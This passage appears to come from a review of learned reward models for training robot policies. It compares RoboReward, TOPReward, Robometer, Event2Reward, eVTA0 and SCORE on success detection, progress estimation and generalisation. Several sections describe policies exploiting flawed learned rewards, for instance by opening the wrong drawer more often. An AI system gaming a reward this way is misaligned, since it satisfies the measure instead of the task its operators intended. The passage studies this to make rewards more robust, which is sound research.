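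The human verdict gave the best results on both tasks, although a lead of two successes on the drawer means little with 20 trials. RoboReward had a larger advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots. The Google model made some basic errors, such as giving 2 out of 5 when the drawer opened. It gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and its written description of that video included a grasp and a pull that had not happened.

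### Why a good detector can be a poor reward

TOPReward needs no reward training at all. Chen and colleagues show an existing vision-language model the video so far, state that it completes the task, and ask whether the statement is true. The reward is

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

This avoids asking the model to write a number, which many openly available models do badly. The reward clearly depends on the instruction. On 150 successful runs, it averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with one from another task, which correspond to probabilities of about 19 and 0.6 per cent.

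To detect success, Chen and colleagues combined how much the balance between "True" and "False" shifted during the run with the answer to a yes-or-no question about the full video. On 279 episodes, 150 of them successful, the area under the curve was 0.965, meaning that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5 per cent of the time. Robometer, which had been trained to detect success, reached 0.930.

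But the 129 failures in this test did not come from a policy trained to raise TOPReward's score. An average can also hide a weak spot, as Robometer's did with the wrong-drawer failures. For two kinds of failure, Luo and colleagues write the area under the curve as

$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda)A_N,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object, and $A_W$ and $A_N$ are the areas for those failures and for all others. In their drawer task, $\lambda$ was about 0.17. Robometer's overall area of 0.85 combined about 0.91 for ordinary failures with 0.54 for wrong-drawer failures. By the same formula, a detector could reach 0.965 while merely guessing on one failure in twenty, or about six of TOPReward's 129. Nothing shows that TOPReward has such a blind spot, but the test could not rule one out, and reinforcement learning would make those failures more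 common.

Detecting a finished task is also different from detecting a setback. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, Wu and colleagues tested whether rewards rose as successful demonstrations progressed and fell as the robot moved away from completion, scoring each from −1 to 1. With two sizes of underlying model, TOPReward scored 0.71 and 0.76 on progress but −0.58 and −0.34 on setbacks, so its reward tended to rise when the robot undid its work. The progress measure is easy to satisfy, because a reward that simply increased with time would score 1.

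Chen and colleagues used TOPReward to improve policies only through imitation. For each of six tasks, they collected 50 demonstrations and gave more weight to steps at which the score rose, up to twice the normal weight. Results improved on all six tasks. For example, successes at picking up a cube rose from 7 to 10 out of 10. The policy could not exploit the reward because it learned from fixed demonstrations and never chose actions to raise the score. A wrong score could only give a step too much or too little weight. Chen and colleagues did not test TOPReward in online reinforcement learning. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues likewise write that an accurate estimate of progress may be unsuitable for controlling a robot, and that a reward may improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully.

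### When progress goes backwards

Many progress models learn to predict what fraction of a successful demonstration's time has elapsed, so the frame five seconds into a ten-second demonstration gets a label of 0.5. This works reasonably well for smooth demonstrations, but if the robot drops a cup, the frame after the drop gets a higher label than the frame a second earlier, when the cup was still in the gripper.

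Nie and colleagues therefore label events such as stalls, losses and recoveries. Nobody has to decide whether a dropped cup represents 20 or 30 per cent progress. The annotator only marks that the robot was further along before the drop and again after picking the cup up. If $p_a$ and $p_r$ are the scores before the drop and after the recovery, the loss for a moment in between is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; p_t - \min(p_a,p_r) + m\bigr)^2.$$

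The margin $m$ is the minimum required drop in score. With scores of 0.6 before and 0.5 after, and a margin of 0.1, the model is penalized whenever it scores the dropped cup above 0.4.

Without the clock labels, these comparisons don't set the scale of the scores. A model that continued training on comparisons alone satisfied 59 per cent of them on new failed runs, but its scores varied by only 0.002 within a run, far too little to guide a robot. With both kinds of label, the model's scores varied by 0.51, but it satisfied only 54 per cent of the comparisons, compared with 42 per cent with clock labels alone.

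Even so, adding event comparisons to clock labels improved learning. On four simulated tasks, average success over the course of training was 36.7 per cent with both and 19.6 per cent with clock labels alone. Adding preferences between whole runs instead, as Robometer does, gave 19.4 per cent. All three versions started from the same model, so these results are better evidence that event comparisons help than a comparison between finished systems would be.

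On real robots, the researchers adapted Event2Reward and Robometer to each task with five successful and five flawed runs. Marking the events took about a minute per task. After 30 minutes of training, including resets, the success rates were:

| Tasks | True task reward only | With Robometer | With Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three precise insertions | 23.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| Three object-handling tasks | 66.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

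Each figure averages three training runs per task, with 20 test episodes per run. In a separate plug-insertion experiment, the robot first succeeded ten times in a row after 15 minutes with Event2Reward and after about 45 minutes with the sparse reward. Each method was run only once, so the threefold difference is a rough estimate.

The robot received the true task reward in every condition, so the experiments show that a learned progress score can speed up training, but not whether it could replace a reliable success signal. The robot also eventually solved plug insertion with only the sparse reward, so part of the learned score's advantage after 30 minutes may disappear with more training.

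### Predicting success instead of progress

Wu and colleagues object more fundamentally to progress scores that rise with time. A policy in training often stalls or fails, and a model trained on expert demonstrations has had few examples of such runs. They instead train eVTA0 on the policy's own runs, labelled only as successes or failures. At the last step, the target is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At each earlier step, the target is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that also receives the next image. The outcome therefore spreads backwards through the run, much as rewards do in the corridor.

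A correct success probability has a property that a steadily rising score cannot have. On average, the next prediction equals the current one:

$$\mathbb E[p_{t+1}\mid \text{history up to } t] = p_t.$$

Suppose a policy's first grasp is firm in half of its attempts, and a firm grasp leads to success 80 per cent of the time while a poor one never does. The predicted chance of success is 0.4 before the grasp, then rises to 0.8 if the grasp is firm or falls to 0 if it is poor, so its average stays at 0.4. The change shows which grasp was better, whereas a score based on elapsed time rises after both.

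In Wu and colleagues' test on LIBERO, eVTA0 scored 0.77 on setbacks and Robometer 0.61, after fine-tuning on the same benchmark. Robometer was better at following smooth demonstrations, at 0.98 against 0.84. The researchers then used each reward to improve the same policy over 6,400 episodes. On the suite of long tasks, the success rate changed as follows:

| Reward | Change in success |
|---|---|
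| eVTA0 | +10.8 points |
| Hand-designed reward | +2.2 points |
| True yes-or-no outcome | −1.4 points |
| Robometer | −13.8 points |

The probabilities describe the policy that produced the training runs, so they go out of date as the policy improves. For example, a poor grasp should no longer score 0 once the robot has learned to recover from it. Wu and colleagues therefore retrain eVTA0 on new runs between rounds of policy training. On real robots, this raised success by 20 to 26 percentage points over the starting policy, and by 8 to 12 points over a version with eVTA0 fixed. Only the reward is "demonstration-free", since the simulated policy had already learned from 40 demonstrations. A person or program also still has to judge whether each training run succeeded.

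Nie and colleagues, in contrast, found that Robometer raised success on the same long tasks from 26.8 per cent with the sparse reward to 40.9 per cent, although the results varied widely between runs. On two other LIBERO suites it did worse than the sparse reward, with 34.0 against 36.8 per cent and 56.4 against 66.4 per cent. The two studies used different learning algorithms, and Nie and colleagues used potential-based shaping, so the same model can help or hurt depending on how its score is used in training. Each study also found its own model to be the best, and no neutral study has compared all five.

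### When the starting policy already succeeds

The corridor agent needed a shaped reward because it almost never reached the goal. Many robots now start with a policy learned from demonstrations that sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds 38 per cent of the time, the chance that ten attempts all fail is below 1 per cent. The sparse reward then arrives often enough to learn from, which weakens the case for a learned dense reward.

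*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey et al., 2026) provides the strongest example. Its method, SCORE, starts with a policy that turns random noise into actions and was trained on real demonstrations. SCORE freezes this policy and trains a second one in simulation to choose the noise. The robot can then favour the fastest and most reliable actions it already produces and make small corrections, but it can't learn arbitrary movements that work only because the simulation is inaccurate. SCORE rewards only success, defined by the same condition the researchers use for evaluation.

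Across eight real tasks with a multi-fingered hand, the average success rate rose from 37.8 to 89.9 per cent, while the best alternative method reached 59.5 per cent. The robot also needed 36.8 per cent fewer steps to succeed. Nobody had to design a shaped reward or train a progress model.

The simulator contributes a lot to this result because it runs many attempts in parallel and detects success without error. During training, the part of the algorithm that estimates values can also use the exact simulated state. Yu and colleagues say that learning from sparse rewards can otherwise be inefficient for such tasks. To use the simulator, they had to scan each scene and build a simulation of it. On a real robot, each failed attempt takes time, and something has to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

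Sparse rewards can be enough on real hardware. In the RoboReward experiment, a human verdict at the end of each episode raised the success rate from 5 to 75 per cent in 6,000 steps. Episodes lasted at most 70 steps, so this took at least 86 episodes. The starting policy would have succeeded in only about four of those 86. But a sparse reward slightly lowered success on Wu and colleagues' long tasks, and the robot in the Success Visitation Matching study did not improve with one on two of three tasks.

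Event2Reward's results fit this pattern. Its advantage over the sparse reward was 37 percentage points on the insertions and 23 points on the object-handling tasks, where the robot started with a large pretrained policy. The tasks and algorithms also differed, so the starting policy may explain only part of the gap between the two gains. Dense rewards seem most useful when successes are rare or real attempts are expensive. When successes are common and can be judged reliably, dense rewards help less and add a model that the policy can exploit.

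### Wrong objects, new views and new wording

Restricting a policy to behaviour it already produces does not prevent this exploitation. Luo and colleagues froze a robot policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed sequences of noise, an approach similar to SCORE's. With learned visual rewards, wrong-object failures became more common in 11 of 20 training runs. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer sometimes, so the selector could increase these failures just by choosing that behaviour more often.

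RoboReward gave wrong-drawer runs an average score of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as successful runs, even though it had trained on videos with mismatched instructions and its scoring guide gives the lowest score to a robot that handles the wrong object. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. Its scores apparently reflected whether the robot opened a drawer, but not which drawer it opened.

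Accuracy also varies between robots and cameras. In a comparison of 22 models released by the end of 2025, RoboReward's larger model had the lowest average error, at 0.67 levels. Its error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.39 on first-person videos of a two-armed robot. Answering 3 every time would give an error below 1.39 if the true scores were evenly spread. The robot, task and camera all differ between these two sets, so it is unclear which caused the higher error. The test instructions were new, but most of the robots had appeared in training.

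*Robometer* includes a stricter test, with 976 runs from three laboratories and six kinds of robot body, three of which were absent from its training data. On this test, Robometer's ranking score was 0.64, compared with 0.47 for the larger RoboReward model. On a real robot, Robometer's reward raised success at one task from 20 to 85 per cent, and RoboReward's raised it to 55 per cent. However, Wu and colleagues found that, without fine-tuning, Robometer's scores had almost no correlation with progress on LIBERO (−0.01). This is surprising because Robometer's training data included simulated LIBERO runs, so differences in how the two groups fed it video may partly explain the result.

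Wording and formatting can also cause errors. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing an instruction can produce contradictory rewards for the same run. Putting TOPReward's question in the usual chat format can make its scores much worse.

Luo and colleagues found a fix for wrong-object failures that needs no labels. After each simulated run, the program renders the video again with every object the instruction does not name back in its original position, then gives the new frames to Robometer. A robot that opened the wrong drawer therefore appears to have done nothing. In the cube-stacking arrangement where Robometer had made wrong-object stacks more common, training with the new frames eliminated those stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent. Drawer policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of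 trials on a real robot, compared with 24.2 per cent for policies trained with ordinary Robometer scores. The fix works only for training in simulation, because a real run cannot be filmed again with the wrong drawer closed.
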